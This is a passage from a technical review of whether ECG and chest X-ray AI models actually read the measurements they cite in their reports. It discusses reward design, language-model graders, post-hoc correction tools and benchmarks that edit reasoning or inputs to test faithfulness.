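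These results don't show that the measurements helped. The ablations by Lan and colleagues vary the inputs, using either the signal alone or the signal and image together. They don't include a model trained on equally long explanations of the same recordings without measurements, so they can't separate the effect of the measurements from the effect of 30,000 more detailed reports. Cardiologists who reviewed examples also disagreed with some of the training text. In one case, GPT-4o had ruled out ischaemia (a shortage of blood to the heart muscle) where a cardiologist suspected it.

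### Textbook thresholds and a reward for evidence

The ECG-R1 paper argues that GPT-4o's general knowledge put medical errors into GEM's training text. One explanation confused low voltage in the limb leads with the criteria for a thickened left ventricle. To prevent such errors, the ECG-R1 team gave another language model, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, the FeatureDB measurements along with steps and thresholds from an ECG textbook, such as counting a QTc of up to 440 ms as normal. DeepSeek wrote 30,000 explanations in six fixed steps, from rhythm to final reasoning.

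The diagnosis still came first. *ECG-R1* prompts DeepSeek to use the existing report as an "answer key" and to supply visual evidence for it. The prompt describes the ECG image as only a placeholder and forbids DeepSeek to mention that the image is missing. The textbook steps associate right bundle branch block with a double-peaked QRS complex in V1, a shape that none of FeatureDB's 14 features records. If DeepSeek described that shape, it could only have inferred it from the diagnosis.

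With the same recordings and model design, training on the new explanations instead of GEM's raised diagnosis accuracy from 74.3% to 79.3% and the score for citing ECG features from 66.2 to 79.9. Both sets of explanations used the same measurements, so the improvement must come from the thresholds, the fixed steps or the change of writer.

ECG-R1 then goes through reinforcement learning, as X-Ragent did. With the weights the developers chose, the reward is

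R = F + A + E.

F is 1 if the report contains any reasoning and 0 otherwise. A is the number of diagnoses shared by the model and the existing report, divided by the number of distinct diagnoses across both. If the existing report lists sinus rhythm, ventricular bigeminy (an extra beat after every normal one), left atrial enlargement and a prolonged QT interval, and the model names only the first two, A is 2/4, or 0.5.

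DeepSeek extracts up to three short phrases from each step of the reference explanation. The evidence reward, E, is the share of them that appear in the same step of the model's report, averaged over the six steps. If the phrases for one step are "left axis deviation" and "prolonged QRS duration", a report that contains both gets full credit for that step, whether it gives the QRS as 142 ms or 190 ms. With simple matching, even "no left axis deviation" would count, because it contains the phrase. If an extracted phrase includes a number, the model has to match the number in DeepSeek's text.

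The reward depends on the patient's ECG only through text that DeepSeek wrote from FeatureDB's measurements and the known diagnosis, and never uses the waveform directly. It also adds A and E together, so, as with X-Ragent, a model can earn both without using the evidence to reach the diagnosis.

Adding the reward term E to the other two raised diagnosis accuracy only from 80.0% to 80.3%. The score for citing features rose by two points, and the score for relevant evidence from individual leads rose from 4.7 to 5.8. Without E, the reports became shorter during training. E therefore affected what the model wrote more than what it diagnosed. This could mean that the evidence and the diagnosis were largely separate, or that the model already had most of the evidence it needed.

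In one published case, ECG-R1 gets both the QT measurement and the diagnosis wrong. The existing report lists a prolonged QT interval, but ECG-R1 gives a QTc of "approximately 440 ms", the highest value its textbook counts as normal, and rules out prolongation. It gives the same figure for another of the four published cases. It may be repeating a typical value, though two cases can't establish that. The paper acknowledges that QT estimates are still weak and proposes training that penalises numerical error directly, which the ordinary loss doesn't do.

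### A second language model as the grader

Most of these scores come from a language model that compares the generated report with the existing one. The grading prompt contains the two texts and a list of criteria, but not the ECG or FeatureDB's measurements. A report gets 80 out of 100 for citing ECG features if "ECG findings are explicitly cited and linked to diagnoses".

Suppose the existing report says only "sinus rhythm, left bundle branch block", and the true QRS duration is 142 ms. One model writes "QRS 142 ms with a broad negative complex in V1, consistent with left bundle branch block". Another writes the same sentence with 180 ms. The grader has no reference value, and both numbers fit the diagnosis, so both reports deserve the same mark under the criteria. The grader could penalize a QRS of 90 ms, because that contradicts the diagnosis, but it can't detect a wrong value that fits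 the diagnosis.

The existing reports are often brief. In one of GEM's published examples, the whole report is "Atrial fibrillation". GEM gave the heart rate as 102 beats per minute, while GPT-4o's explanation, written from the measurements, gave about 107. In another example the figures were 121 and 132. These differences would hardly affect treatment, but a grader comparing GEM's text with the existing report would have had no heart rate to check GEM's figure against. *Phrase-grounded Fact-checking for Automatically Generated Chest X-ray Reports* (2025) raises a similar objection in radiology, that language models used as judges can also hallucinate and may not check their conclusions against the patient's image. LuminaECG's developers avoided this problem by comparing the stated intervals with measured ones.

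The results also depend on which language model grades the reports. On the same set of recordings, GEM's diagnosis accuracy is 86% with GPT-4o as the grader, 79% with GLM-5 and 75% with DeepSeek. *ECG-R1* attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and DeepSeek to how they divide a report into separate diagnoses. Any diagnosis that receives more than zero points counts as correct. For one ECG, GPT-4o gave credit for a slow rhythm and an old heart attack, and listed nothing as wrong. DeepSeek listed six diagnoses and gave no points to two that the existing report did not support, so the accuracy was 67%.

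In the ECG-R1 study, DeepSeek also wrote the training explanations, chose the phrases for the reward and graded the finished reports, so it may have given higher scores to text that resembled its own. When GLM-5 graded the reports, ECG-R1 still scored higher than GEM in diagnosis accuracy (83% to 79%) and in citing features (87 to 74). But the gain in accuracy from reinforcement learning was 0.2 points, compared with 1.0 under DeepSeek's grading, and GEM did slightly better on evidence from individual leads.

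Four cardiologists also rated reports on 100 ECGs. They gave ECG-R1 an average of 4.34 out of 5 for freedom from medical errors, compared with 3.89 for GEM and 2.83 for GPT-5.1, a general-purpose OpenAI model from late 2025. These ratings don't depend on a language model's judgement, but they cover medical errors of every kind, so they don't show how often a stated interval was wrong.

General-purpose models did badly throughout. With DeepSeek as the grader, GPT-5.1 had a diagnosis accuracy of 31% and Gemini 3 Pro had 13%. None of the six medical models without special ECG training reached 30%. *ECG-R1* describes their reports as well structured and full of the right terms but often wrong, and concludes that severe hallucination is widespread. The low accuracy is good evidence that the reports were unreliable, but weaker evidence of hallucination, because the scores don't distinguish findings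 the model invented from those it misread.

### Replacing invented measurements in X-ray reports

Another approach leaves the report-writing model unchanged and checks its numbers afterwards. *FactCheXcker* (Heiman, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does this for chest X-rays. It focuses on the distance from the tip of a ventilated patient's breathing tube to the carina, the point where the windpipe divides, because this distance made up 78% of the measurements in the generated reports examined. A badly placed tube can deprive the patient of oxygen.

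When a report mentions a tube, a small language model, GPT-4o mini, writes a request to measure the tube's position and a short program to carry it out. The program calls one network to check whether the film shows a tube and another to locate the tube's tip and the carina, then converts the distance between them from pixels to centimetres. GPT-4o mini puts the new value into the report, or deletes the mention if there is no tube.

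Heiman and colleagues applied this to reports from eleven models:

| Average over eleven models | Original reports | Corrected reports |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error in the tube's distance from the carina | 1.93 cm | 0.82 cm |
| Reported tubes that were really there | 49% | 65% |
| Precision of the verdict on the tube's placement | 84% | 94% |

They describe the first result as an improvement of 135%, which is the reduction divided by the corrected error. The reduction is about 58% of the original error. Some of it may come from adding missing numbers, because the scoring treats a missing distance as zero. The correction helped ten of the eleven models but raised RadFM's mean error from 0.65 to 1.04 cm.

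The measuring tools also make mistakes. The network that locates the tip and the carina had a mean error of 0.94 cm and a largest error of 12.15 cm. Radiologists reviewed 20 failures and attributed 12 to confusion with another tube, 7 to a carina hidden by haze and 1 to a rotated film. The system examines only reports that mention a tube, so it can't add a mention of a tube that the original model missed.

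FactCheXcker updates both the distance and the report's statement about whether the tube is correctly placed. Heiman and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini could not reliably tell whether a value was above or below a threshold, even when given the value. They therefore use a fixed rule that labels the placement correct if the distance is between 3 and 7 cm and incorrect otherwise. If a tube is at 3.5 cm but the software measures 2.6 cm, an error of about average size, the correct placement will be labeled incorrect.

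The new verdict is faithful to the new number because the rule computes it from that number. This doesn't make the original model's verdict faithful or change the rest of the report. If a similar tool corrected "QRS 142 ms" to "QRS 131 ms" in the ECG report, the measurement would become accurate, but "left bundle branch block" would stay as the model had written it. A correction to 96 ms would contradict the diagnosis, and a clinician could investigate why. At 131 ms the number and the diagnosis still agree, so the report looks more trustworthy even though the correction hasn't changed how the model reached its diagnosis.

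## Tests of whether language models read the measurements they cite

To find out how a model reached its diagnosis, researchers have to change something the model receives or writes and see whether the diagnosis changes.

### What each kind of test can show

Take the report "QRS 142 ms, consistent with left bundle branch block". Researchers can test it in five ways:

| Test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
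|---|---|---|
| Measure the QRS complex on the same ECG | Whether 142 ms is right | Whether the diagnosis depended on it |
| Withhold the ECG | Whether the model needs an ECG to give its answers | Which part of the ECG it uses |
| Substitute another patient's ECG | Whether the answers follow the individual patient | Which feature they follow |
| Change "142" to "96" in the text before the model writes the diagnosis | Whether the diagnosis follows the written number | Whether the number came from the ECG |
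| Narrow the QRS complex in the signal itself | Whether the number and the diagnosis respond to that feature | Whether the diagnosis depends on the written number |

The last two tests work best together. If narrowing the complex in the signal changes both the number and the diagnosis, the model evidently responds to the width of the complex, but it may have produced the number and the diagnosis separately. Changing the written number but not the signal would show whether the diagnosis depends on that number.

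### A step-by-step examination on 17 diagnoses

Oh and colleagues used their measuring pipeline to build about 6,400 test cases from two public ECG collections, PTB-XL and MIMIC-IV-ECG. For each of 17 diagnoses, they aimed to take 100 ECGs with the condition and 100 without it from each collection, though rare conditions have fewer. They kept only ECGs on which the collection's label agreed with the pipeline. Three specialists checked 147 representative cases, and the research team reviewed the rest under the specialists' supervision.

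Each case begins with a plain question, such as whether the ECG suggests left bundle branch block. The model then goes through four steps for every finding that the diagnosis requires:

1. It chooses the criterion to examine, such as the QRS duration.
2. It answers whether the finding is present on this ECG.
3. It locates the evidence. Depending on the finding, it picks the leads that show it, a stretch of the recording that contains the wave, or the range that contains the measurement. For a prolonged QRS complex, the ranges are 120–130 ms, 130–140 ms, 140–150 ms, 150–160 ms and above 160 ms.
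4. It decides whether the diagnosis is confirmed, ruled out or still in need of further findings.

One route to a diagnosis of left bundle branch block has four findings, so the model goes through the steps four times. Cases average about eleven questions. Gemini 3 Flash matches each reply to one of the listed options and doesn't judge how well the reply is written.

Oh and colleagues tested 19 models. ECG-R1, which was trained on explanations written to fit known diagnoses, did best on the opening question, with 85.9% correct on PTB-XL and 80.4% on MIMIC-IV-ECG. Its training data included ECGs from both collections, which probably helped. GPT-5.2 scored 67.7% and 64.2%, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 63.7% and 57.8%. Many of the other models scored close to chance.

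Every model failed most of the chains. Under the strict rule, one wrong answer at any step fails the chain, and the best result was 6.8% of chains completed, by Gemini 3 Flash on PTB-XL. A looser rule does not count it as an error when a model decides too early that it has enough evidence, and the best result rose to 11.3%. Random answering completed about 0.2% of chains.

Two physicians, a general practitioner and a board-certified internist, took the same test on 147 cases. They completed between 51% and 76% of the chains, depending on the physician and the collection. On the PTB-XL cases, both answered 86% of the opening questions correctly, and ECG-R1 answered 85% correctly. But the physicians completed 56% and 71% of the chains, while ECG-R1 completed 8%.

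Accuracy on individual questions shows where the models failed. Each cell below gives the PTB-XL figure first, then the MIMIC-IV-ECG figure.

| Reader | Chooses the criterion | Says whether the finding is present | Locates the wave | Chooses the measurement range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEM | 60% / 63% | 64% / 65% | 28% / 27% | 26% / 22% |
| ECG-R1 | 85% / 85% | 73% / 69% | 26% / 38% | 30% / 24% |
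| Gemini 3 Flash | 96% / 98% | 61% / 60% | 53% / 51% | 36% / 55% |
| General practitioner | 100% / 98% | 90% / 87% | 100% / 99% | 95% / 93% |
| Internist | 100% / 100% | 93% / 98% | 99% / 96% | 100% / 97% |

Guessing among five ranges would be right 20% of the time. GEM and ECG-R1, the two models in the table trained to write intervals into ECG reports, did only slightly better. Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose model, located waves and chose ranges better than they did, but diagnosed less accurately.

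The strict rule makes the difference between models and physicians look larger than it is on any single question. Over ten steps, a reader who gets 95% of answers right will complete about 60% of chains, while one who gets 75% right will complete about 6%. Some clinicians also diagnose from one unmistakable sign without working through the rest, and Oh and colleagues acknowledge that their test penalises this. The physicians could answer the measurement questions from the same images, so unreadable ECGs don't explain the models' low scores on those questions.

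When three of the models had to write the time or the value themselves instead of choosing from options, completion fell slightly, for example from 6.4% to 5.8% for ECG-R1 on PTB-XL, so the multiple-choice format wasn't the main obstacle either.

These figures also suggest that ECG-R1 doesn't reach its diagnoses through the findings it reports. If it did, and diagnosing left bundle branch block required four findings, then at 73% accuracy per finding and with independent errors it would recognise all four in only 28% of patients with the condition. That figure is rough, because the errors may not be independent and accuracy probably varies between findings, but the model's accuracy on the opening question is far higher.

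### Taking the ECG away

To see how much the models used the ECG, Oh and colleagues repeated the test on GEM, ECG-R1 and Gemini 3 Flash, first without the ECG and then with one from another patient with a different diagnosis. The progress score in the table counts how many of the four steps a model passes for each finding. After a mistake, the model receives the true answers for that finding and moves on to the next finding. The figures are for PTB-XL.

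| Model | ECG supplied | Opening question | Whole chain | Progress (0–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEM | The patient's own | 84.4% | 4.4% | 1.34 |
| | None | 55.4% | 2.2% | 1.03 |
| | Another patient's | 54.9% | 1.8% | 0.99 |
| ECG-R1 | The patient's own | 85.9% | 6.4% | 1.79 |
| | None | 50.1% | 0.4% | 1.51 |
| | Another patient's | 54.2% | 3.4% | 1.51 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | The patient's own | 63.7% | 6.8% | 2.08 |
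| | None | 55.1% | 2.5% | 1.88 |
| | Another patient's | 55.5% | 5.4% | 1.85 |

Without the right ECG, accuracy on the opening question fell to chance, so the models use the patient's ECG for their diagnoses. GEM's accuracy without an ECG exactly matched the share of cases in which the correct answer is "no" (55.4% in PTB-XL and 50.7% in MIMIC-IV-ECG), so it probably answered "no" every time.

The progress scores fell much less, and the models kept 72% to 91% of their original scores across both collections and both controls. Oh and colleagues conclude that the models get an overall impression from the ECG, which is enough for a diagnosis, but make little use of it when they have to find a particular wave or measure an interval.

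The 72% to 91% range looks more surprising than it is, because a model can earn much of the progress score without an ECG. Choosing the right criterion takes only textbook knowledge and earns one point. Guessing whether the finding is present adds about half a point on average. A model that knew every criterion and guessed the rest would score at least 1.5, which is 72% of Gemini 3 Flash's score with the right ECG. The true answers to earlier steps also describe the patient, so a model without an ECG can use them to infer something about later findings.

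The score gain from having the right ECG is more informative. Compared with having no ECG, this gain is 0.20 points for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.31 for GEM. The physicians scored between 3.4 and 3.8, about two points more than the guessing strategy. Gemini 3 Flash completed 5.4% of chains with another patient's ECG and 6.8% with the right one, so a completed chain is poor evidence that it read the ECG it was given.

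The experiment doesn't fully support the phrase "global impression", because its controls replace or remove the whole ECG and so can't show which part of it the diagnosis depends on. A network might respond strongly to the width of the QRS complex but be unable to express that width in milliseconds or locate the complex on a timeline. Its diagnosis would then rest on a local feature that clinicians recognise, even though its answers about that feature were unreliable. The controls do support the narrower conclusion that a measurement these models state is weak evidence about both the patient and the basis of the diagnosis.

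### Why the correct reasoning made some models worse

Oh and colleagues also gave each model the true answers to every step and asked only for the final decision. Hulu-Med, a medical model with 32 billion parameters, improved from 57% to 99% on PTB-XL, and Gemini 3 Flash from 64% to 92%. ECG-R1 fell from 86% to 23%, below the 34% achieved by random answering.

The form of the answer explains much of the drop, so the drop doesn't by itself show that ECG-R1 can't reason from evidence. The opening question accepts only "yes" or "no". The final decision adds a third option, that further findings are required, and ECG-R1 often chose it even when it already had every finding. When Oh and colleagues removed that option and again supplied all the findings, ECG-R1 answered about 90% of cases correctly.

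Even then, it sometimes gave the answer that was no longer available, in up to 18% of replies in one part of the experiment. Each such reply counted as wrong. Oh and colleagues attribute the behaviour to training on a narrow range of instructions. They add that an experiment that varies only the prompt would be needed to show that a single option or wording caused the whole drop.

The same sensitivity may have lowered the ECG-specific models' scores on other questions, since their developers trained them mainly to write reports. A model might measure a QRS complex better in a report than in answer to an unfamiliar question. Poor answers to follow-up questions are still a problem for clinicians, because a clinician who doubts "QRS 142 ms" will naturally ask where the complex begins and ends, and these models can't reliably answer.

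### Checking written findings against the signal

Xu and colleagues avoid the problem of unfamiliar questions by checking models' own explanations. In their method, ECG_ReasonEval, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.5 splits an explanation into separate findings, writes a short program to test each one, and runs the program on the recorded signal. A separate neural network marks the waves, so the agent doesn't have to write code to do so.

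Xu and colleagues first tried the checker on cardiologists' notes, because nearly all the findings in them should be true. They used 1,000 ECGs, 100 to adjust the method and 900 to test it. The checker confirmed 83% of the individual findings and every finding in 67% of the notes. They then reversed terms in the notes, for example changing "wide" to "narrow" or "elevation" to "depression". The checker still confirmed every finding in 12% of the altered notes.

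Physicians reviewed the cases from the adjustment set in which the checker had rejected a cardiologist's note. They attributed 63% of these disagreements to errors by the wave-marking network. In another 17%, they agreed unanimously that the note was wrong. One such note described flattened ST segments in the limb leads, which a reviewer attributed to artefact. The set had only about 100 notes, so these percentages are probably based on a few dozen disagreements. They still show that a cardiologist's note is an imperfect standard and that better wave marking would improve the checker most.

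The models' explanations did much worse than the cardiologists' notes. Given a plotted ECG, Gemini 3.1 Pro had every finding confirmed in 15% to 16% of its explanations on each of four diagnostic tasks. For Claude Opus 4.5, also given a plotted ECG, the figure was 3% to 6%. Two models that process the signal directly each did better on one task. OpenTSLM reached 30% on wave shapes and QoQ-Med reached 25% on heart rhythm, but neither exceeded 9% on its other tasks.

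The difference between Gemini 3.1 Pro and the cardiologists is smaller for individual findings than for whole explanations. The checker confirmed 63% to 67% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's findings, compared with 83% of the cardiologists'. As with Oh and colleagues' chains, a few errors per explanation are enough to make most explanations fail. But Gemini 3.1 Pro's explanations passed in full only slightly more often than notes that Xu and colleagues had deliberately falsified. This comparison is loose because the explanations and notes may differ in length and in the kind of finding they contain.

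The other half of ECG_ReasonEval checks the medical logic of a model's explanation. Xu and colleagues collected diagnostic criteria from four online references, including LITFL and Wikipedia. The software removes the diagnosis from the explanation and searches the collection for the criteria closest in meaning to the remaining text. The explanation scores well if those criteria belong to the patient's true diagnosis. When three physicians wrote criteria from their own knowledge, the closest match belonged to the right diagnosis 79% to 83% of the time. For Gemini 3.1 Pro's explanations, the rate was 28% to 47%, depending on the task.

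Xu and colleagues call the first check "perception" and the second "deduction". Deduction correlated at 0.70 with the accuracy of the final diagnosis, and perception at only 0.18. They take this as a sign that a model can diagnose well without reading the signal correctly.

The higher correlation comes partly from the scoring method. Suppose a patient has left bundle branch block, but a model reports an irregular rhythm without P waves and diagnoses atrial fibrillation. Those findings do indicate atrial fibrillation, but the explanation scores zero for deduction because the criteria it matches are for the wrong disease. A wrong diagnosis therefore usually gets a low deduction score, even when the logic is good.

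The low correlation for perception doesn't have this flaw, but it has another possible explanation. A model can score high on perception and still get the diagnosis wrong if the true findings it states don't bear on the diagnosis, such as a regular rhythm in a patient whose problem is the shape of the QRS complex. The models also weren't very accurate, with a best result of 39% on any task, so the study provides little evidence about the explanations a highly accurate model would give. It does show that a clinician can't infer from a correct diagnosis that the findings printed with it are correct.

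### The same examination on chest X-rays

Oh and colleagues modelled their protocol on the chest X-ray protocol in *CXReasonBench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2025), which used 1,200 cases covering 12 tasks. Software traced the anatomy and computed the reference measurements, and a clinical expert reviewed the outlines.

In the test for heart size, which ends at the first mistake, a model first says whether the heart is enlarged. It then selects the cardiothoracic ratio as the criterion, picks out the images that highlight the heart and the width of the chest, chooses a narrow range for the ratio, such as 0.50 to 0.52, and makes a final decision.

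The test included twelve models, all from 2025 or earlier. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest completion score, 17 out of 100, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash with 13 and GPT-4.1 with 8. These scores are statistically adjusted for the number of attempts, so they aren't plain percentages. On average, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed just under two of the four stages. It identified the right structures for heart size 75% of the time, but only 47% of the time for judging how deeply the patient had breathed in, which requires finding the diaphragm, a rib and an imaginary vertical line through the collarbone.

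If a model answered that it didn't know or rejected the criterion it was offered, it was given the landmarks with their coordinates and an explanation of the calculation. Gemini 2.5 Pro's completion score was 56 with this help, and 0 when it then had to repeat the task on a new film without the landmarks. So it could do the arithmetic when given the landmark positions, but a worked example didn't enable it to find them.

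To look for signs that models hadn't made the measurement they claimed, Lee and colleagues also asked for the ratio twice, first as a range and then as a value with the final decision. A model that chose 0.50 to 0.52 and then wrote 0.56 was inconsistent. Gemini 2.5 Flash was consistent 44% of the time when working alone and 58% when it had the landmarks. Lee and colleagues infer that models working alone tend to estimate by eye instead of calculating.

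For Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, the figures were 68% and 70%, so this explanation has little support for the strongest model. A consistent answer is only weak evidence that a model used the measurement, since it can repeat a number it never used. The inconsistent answers are more informative, because a decision can't follow from a measurement that the model changes as it writes the decision.

The test covers only findings that software can derive from the position and size of organs. *CheXpercept* (2026) notes that the test omits detailed perception of lesions in the lungs and heart, so it can't show whether models recognize pneumonia better than they measure the heart.

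Radiologists' ratings of the written reasoning are far more favourable, but they measure only its plausibility. In *CheXthought* (2026), three radiologists scored explanations of 300 chest X-rays without knowing who or what had written them. On a scale of 1 to 5, GPT-5.2 averaged 4.14, MedGemma 1.5 averaged 4.13 and Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 3.89, compared with 4.81 for human readers. Some of the contrast with Lee and colleagues' results may reflect progress, since these models are newer, but the tasks also differ.

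### Editing the written reasoning

In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal and Mahanta (2026) changed the stated reasoning of two small medical models, LLaVA-Med v1.5 and MedGemma 4B, while leaving the image alone, which none of the tests described so far does. The models were answering questions about X-rays and CT and MRI scans.

A model first answered a question and gave its reasoning. GPT-4o mini then changed one clinical detail in that reasoning, such as the side, size or presence of an abnormality, and recorded the answer that the edited reasoning implied. For example, if the reasoning said "the heart appears enlarged", the edit might say that it appears normal, which would change the implied answer to "is the heart enlarged?" from yes to no. Finally, the model answered the question again, given the edited reasoning.

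The edit's effect depended on where Bhowal and Mahanta inserted it. When they put it in the prompt under the label "Evidence", LLaVA-Med switched to the answer the edit implied in 33% of cases and MedGemma in 56%. When they put the same words where the model's own reasoning would normally go, so that the model continued writing from there, the figures rose to 74% and 62%. Rewording the reasoning without changing its clinical content altered at most 3.3% of answers, so the models were responding to the changed fact rather than to the new wording.

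How often the answer followed the edit also depended on the type of detail changed. When the edit was placed where the model's own reasoning goes, the answer followed a change of size in 73% of cases for LLaVA-Med and 64% for MedGemma, but a change of side in only 17% and 47%. These figures are approximate because each is based on only 29 to 63 questions. Size is the closest of these details to a measurement, but the edits changed phrases in short answers to yes-or-no questions and didn't move an interval or a ratio across a diagnostic threshold.

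Bhowal and Mahanta conclude that both models use their stated reasoning most of the time, but this may not apply to LLaVA-Med in normal use. LLaVA-Med didn't follow the requested layout, so they separated its justification from its answer and put the justification first. The result shows how the model uses a justification that comes before the answer. If it normally gives the answer first, the justification can't have influenced the answer.

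When a diagnosis follows the text, errors in the text can also make the diagnosis wrong. In the version labelled "Evidence", MedGemma's accuracy fell from 72% with its own reasoning to 48% with the edited reasoning, even though it had the correct image in both cases. If an ECG model depended as much on its written intervals, and read them no better than GEM or ECG-R1 did in Oh and colleagues' test, its explanations would be faithful but its diagnoses would often be wrong.

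Other researchers delete parts of the reasoning instead of changing them. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) describes a test on 100 written medical questions in which researchers blank out one reasoning step at a time and check whether the answer changes. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reports results from a test of this design by Afolabi and colleagues. Removing a step changed the answer for only about 10% of the steps, and it improved the answer about as often as it harmed it.

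This is evidence that the model did not use many of the steps, but a model can rely on a step and still give the same answer when it is deleted. An explanation of left bundle branch block might cite both a wide QRS complex and a deep, broad S wave in V1. If one were deleted, the other would still support the diagnosis. Changing the QRS duration from "142 ms" to "96 ms" is a stricter test because it adds evidence against the diagnosis rather than only removing evidence for it.

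*Breaking the Chain* (2026) describes a two-part test developed outside medicine. If the model's intermediate result is wrong, the researchers correct it and see whether the decision improves. If it is right, they alter it and see whether the decision changes accordingly. For an ECG model, the first part would also show whether a clinician could help a patient by correcting a wrong interval.

### Editing the ECG itself

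To test whether a model reads the PR interval, a researcher could lengthen the interval in a real ECG from 160 ms to 220 ms and leave everything else unchanged. The model should then report about 220 ms and add first-degree AV block to its diagnosis. If it changes the diagnosis but still prints 160 ms, it isn't basing the diagnosis on the number it prints.

*ECG-RSI* has most of what such a test needs. Its software edits a chosen feature of a recorded waveform and then measures the waveform again. It accepts the edit only if the feature has changed by the requested amount and the protected features, such as the QRS duration, have stayed within set tolerances. But *ECG-RSI* uses the edited recordings to write training questions and doesn't compare a model's diagnoses before and after an edit.

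The second measurement is necessary because edits can have side effects. In *ExECG* (2026), for example, software altered a recording until a conventional ECG classifier's probability of atrial fibrillation rose from 0.05% to 77%. The altered trace had some changes typical of the condition, but it may also have had irregular wave shapes that atrial fibrillation doesn't explain. A researcher who saw only the new probability couldn't tell which changes had caused it.

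A system can also appear to run this experiment without changing the ECG. *CARE-ECG* (Khatibi, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions such as whether a shorter QT interval would lower the risk of a heart attack. The system compresses the ECG into learned internal factors and assigns each one a level, such as "high" or "mid". To answer, it changes one factor's level and recalculates the probability of each diagnosis.

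The system computes the diagnosis from the factors, so the diagnosis does depend on them. But the training objective favors factors that reconstruct the waveform and are independent of one another, and it doesn't make any factor equal to the QT interval. A clinician could measure the QT interval on a printed ECG but couldn't confirm that the factor the system changed represents it.

The system's check for invented claims has a similar limitation. It calculates the share of retrieved medical facts that the explanation fails to match, and uses the retrieved text instead if that share is too high. An explanation could repeat every retrieved criterion for a prolonged QT interval and pass, whatever the patient's interval was.

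Text-only tests can change a single value much more easily. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* describes MamaBench, which pairs written cases from one specialty that differ in a single parameter, chosen so that the correct diagnosis changes. A model that gives the same answer to both has missed the parameter or misjudged its importance. This tests whether a model uses a value given in the text, but not whether it can read that value from a signal.

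Newer models have mostly been tested on their final answers. *ECG-RSI* reports scores for GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini-3.8-Flash, both newer than the models in Oh and colleagues' test. They scored 56% to 60% on three multiple-choice ECG tests, and 32% and 33% on ECG-QA, where a model must select exactly the right set of answers. These tests don't require a model to locate a wave or state an interval, so the scores can't show whether newer models read measurements any better.

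## Accuracy and errors compared with end-to-end models

Basing a diagnosis on measurements could make a model less accurate, because a misread interval or misplaced landmark can cause a wrong decision. It could also help by directing the model to the parts of a recording that matter. A fair test would compare two models that share recordings, labels and network size and differ only in whether the decision is based on measurements. The knee models of Koh and colleagues came close to this, and basing the decision on ten clinical signs did not make them less accurate. Most other comparisons change several things at once.

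### The 2020 ECG challenge

The PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge 2020 was a public contest to detect 27 diagnoses in twelve-lead ECGs. In *Practical Lessons on 12-Lead ECG Classification*, Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2022) analysed the 41 ranked entries. The teams had the same labelled training set, though some added outside data, and the organisers scored every entry on the same hidden recordings. The models differed in size and almost everything else.

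All of the top ten entries were end-to-end, but so were 33 of the 41 entries overall. If design did not affect rank, end-to-end entries would still take all of the top ten places about 8% of the time. Across all the scores, the advantage of end-to-end entries was not statistically significant (p = 0.139).

Fifteen teams gave their models hand-designed features, which typically included measurements such as the PR interval and QRS duration. These teams did worse as a group, and by Hong and colleagues' count, none finished in the top ten. But seven of the fifteen used no deep learning, so the comparison is partly between older and newer machine learning. The top-ten count may also be wrong, because the paper's discussion cites one of the three highest-ranked entries as an example of combining traditional features with learned ones. The contest is therefore weak evidence that using measurements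 reduces accuracy.

### Landmarks against a classifier

If a technician positions the breast badly for a mammogram, part of the tissue is missing from the image. One check uses a line from the nipple, perpendicular to the edge of the chest muscle. Positioning is good if the line meets the muscle within the image and poor if it reaches the edge of the image first.

*Landmark Regression with Attention U-Net for Assessing Breast Positioning Quality* (Denizoglu, Tanyel and colleagues, 2026) describes networks trained to locate the nipple and the two ends of the muscle's edge, and a fixed formula that applies the line rule to those points. It compares this method with ResNeXt50, a classifier that outputs "good" or "poor" directly.

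| Model | Agreement with the line rule | Agreement with an expert's overall judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Landmarks, Attention U-Net | 85.5% | 82.2% |
| Landmarks, plain U-Net | 71.8% | 72.4% |
| Classifier, ResNeXt50 | 73.7% | 78.0% |

All three models used the same 2,000 images, but not the same labels or network. The landmark networks learned from the coordinates of three points in each image, and the classifier learned from a single good-or-poor label per image. The classifier also started from a network trained on everyday photographs, while the landmark networks started from scratch and trained for ten times as many passes through the data.

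The plain U-Net did no better than the classifier, so using landmarks was not enough to improve accuracy. The Attention U-Net was trained on the same landmarks and has the same basic structure, with added components that emphasise relevant parts of the image. It reduced the average error in the nipple's position from 7.0 to 3.4 mm, and in this design the better measurements led directly to better decisions, raising accuracy by almost 14 points.

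Scoring against the line rule favours the landmark models, because the reference answers come from applying the same rule to points that a radiologist marked. Against the expert's judgement, the Attention U-Net's lead over the classifier shrinks from 11.8 points to 4.2. The problem is more extreme in *Radiographic Angle-Based Machine Learning Models for the Diagnosis of Pes Planus* (2026), a study of flat and high-arched feet. Its models classify feet from angles, and thresholds on those same angles define the correct answers. The paper acknowledges that this inflates their accuracy.

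### First stages that don't measure anything

Sacroiliitis is inflammation of the joints between the spine and the pelvis. Radiologists grade it from 0 to 4 on CT scans. In *Automated grading and diagnosis of sacroiliitis on CT images*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a network to grade whole scans. In a second version, a segmentation network first outlined the pelvis, software cropped the scan to that region, and the same kind of network graded the crop. Accuracy was 53.3% for whole scans and 74.4% for crops.

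The two versions shared scans, labels and a classifier of 11.2 million parameters, but the second also had the segmentation network. The comparison is well matched, but it tests the effect of cropping rather than measurement. The classifier still computes the grade from pixels and reports no joint width or extent of erosion that a radiologist could check. The improvement probably comes from removing the rest of the body from the input.

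A model can also learn to locate landmarks only as preparation for classifying images. In *Can classification strategies improve automated cervical vertebral maturation staging?*, Lee, Ryu and colleagues (2026) graded the maturity of neck vertebrae, which orthodontists use to time treatment. A network that learned the six stages directly was 67.3% accurate. Two versions that first learned to locate 15 landmarks were 58.8% and 64.4% accurate. All three had the same images, stage labels and underlying network, but the landmark versions also learned from the landmark positions.

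This result doesn't show that landmarks are harmful. The landmark-trained networks may have been less accurate because the researchers kept their early layers fixed while training them to predict the stage, but adjusted all the layers of the direct network. Of the two landmark-trained versions, the one with fewer fixed layers was more accurate. Neither version used landmark positions to predict the stage.

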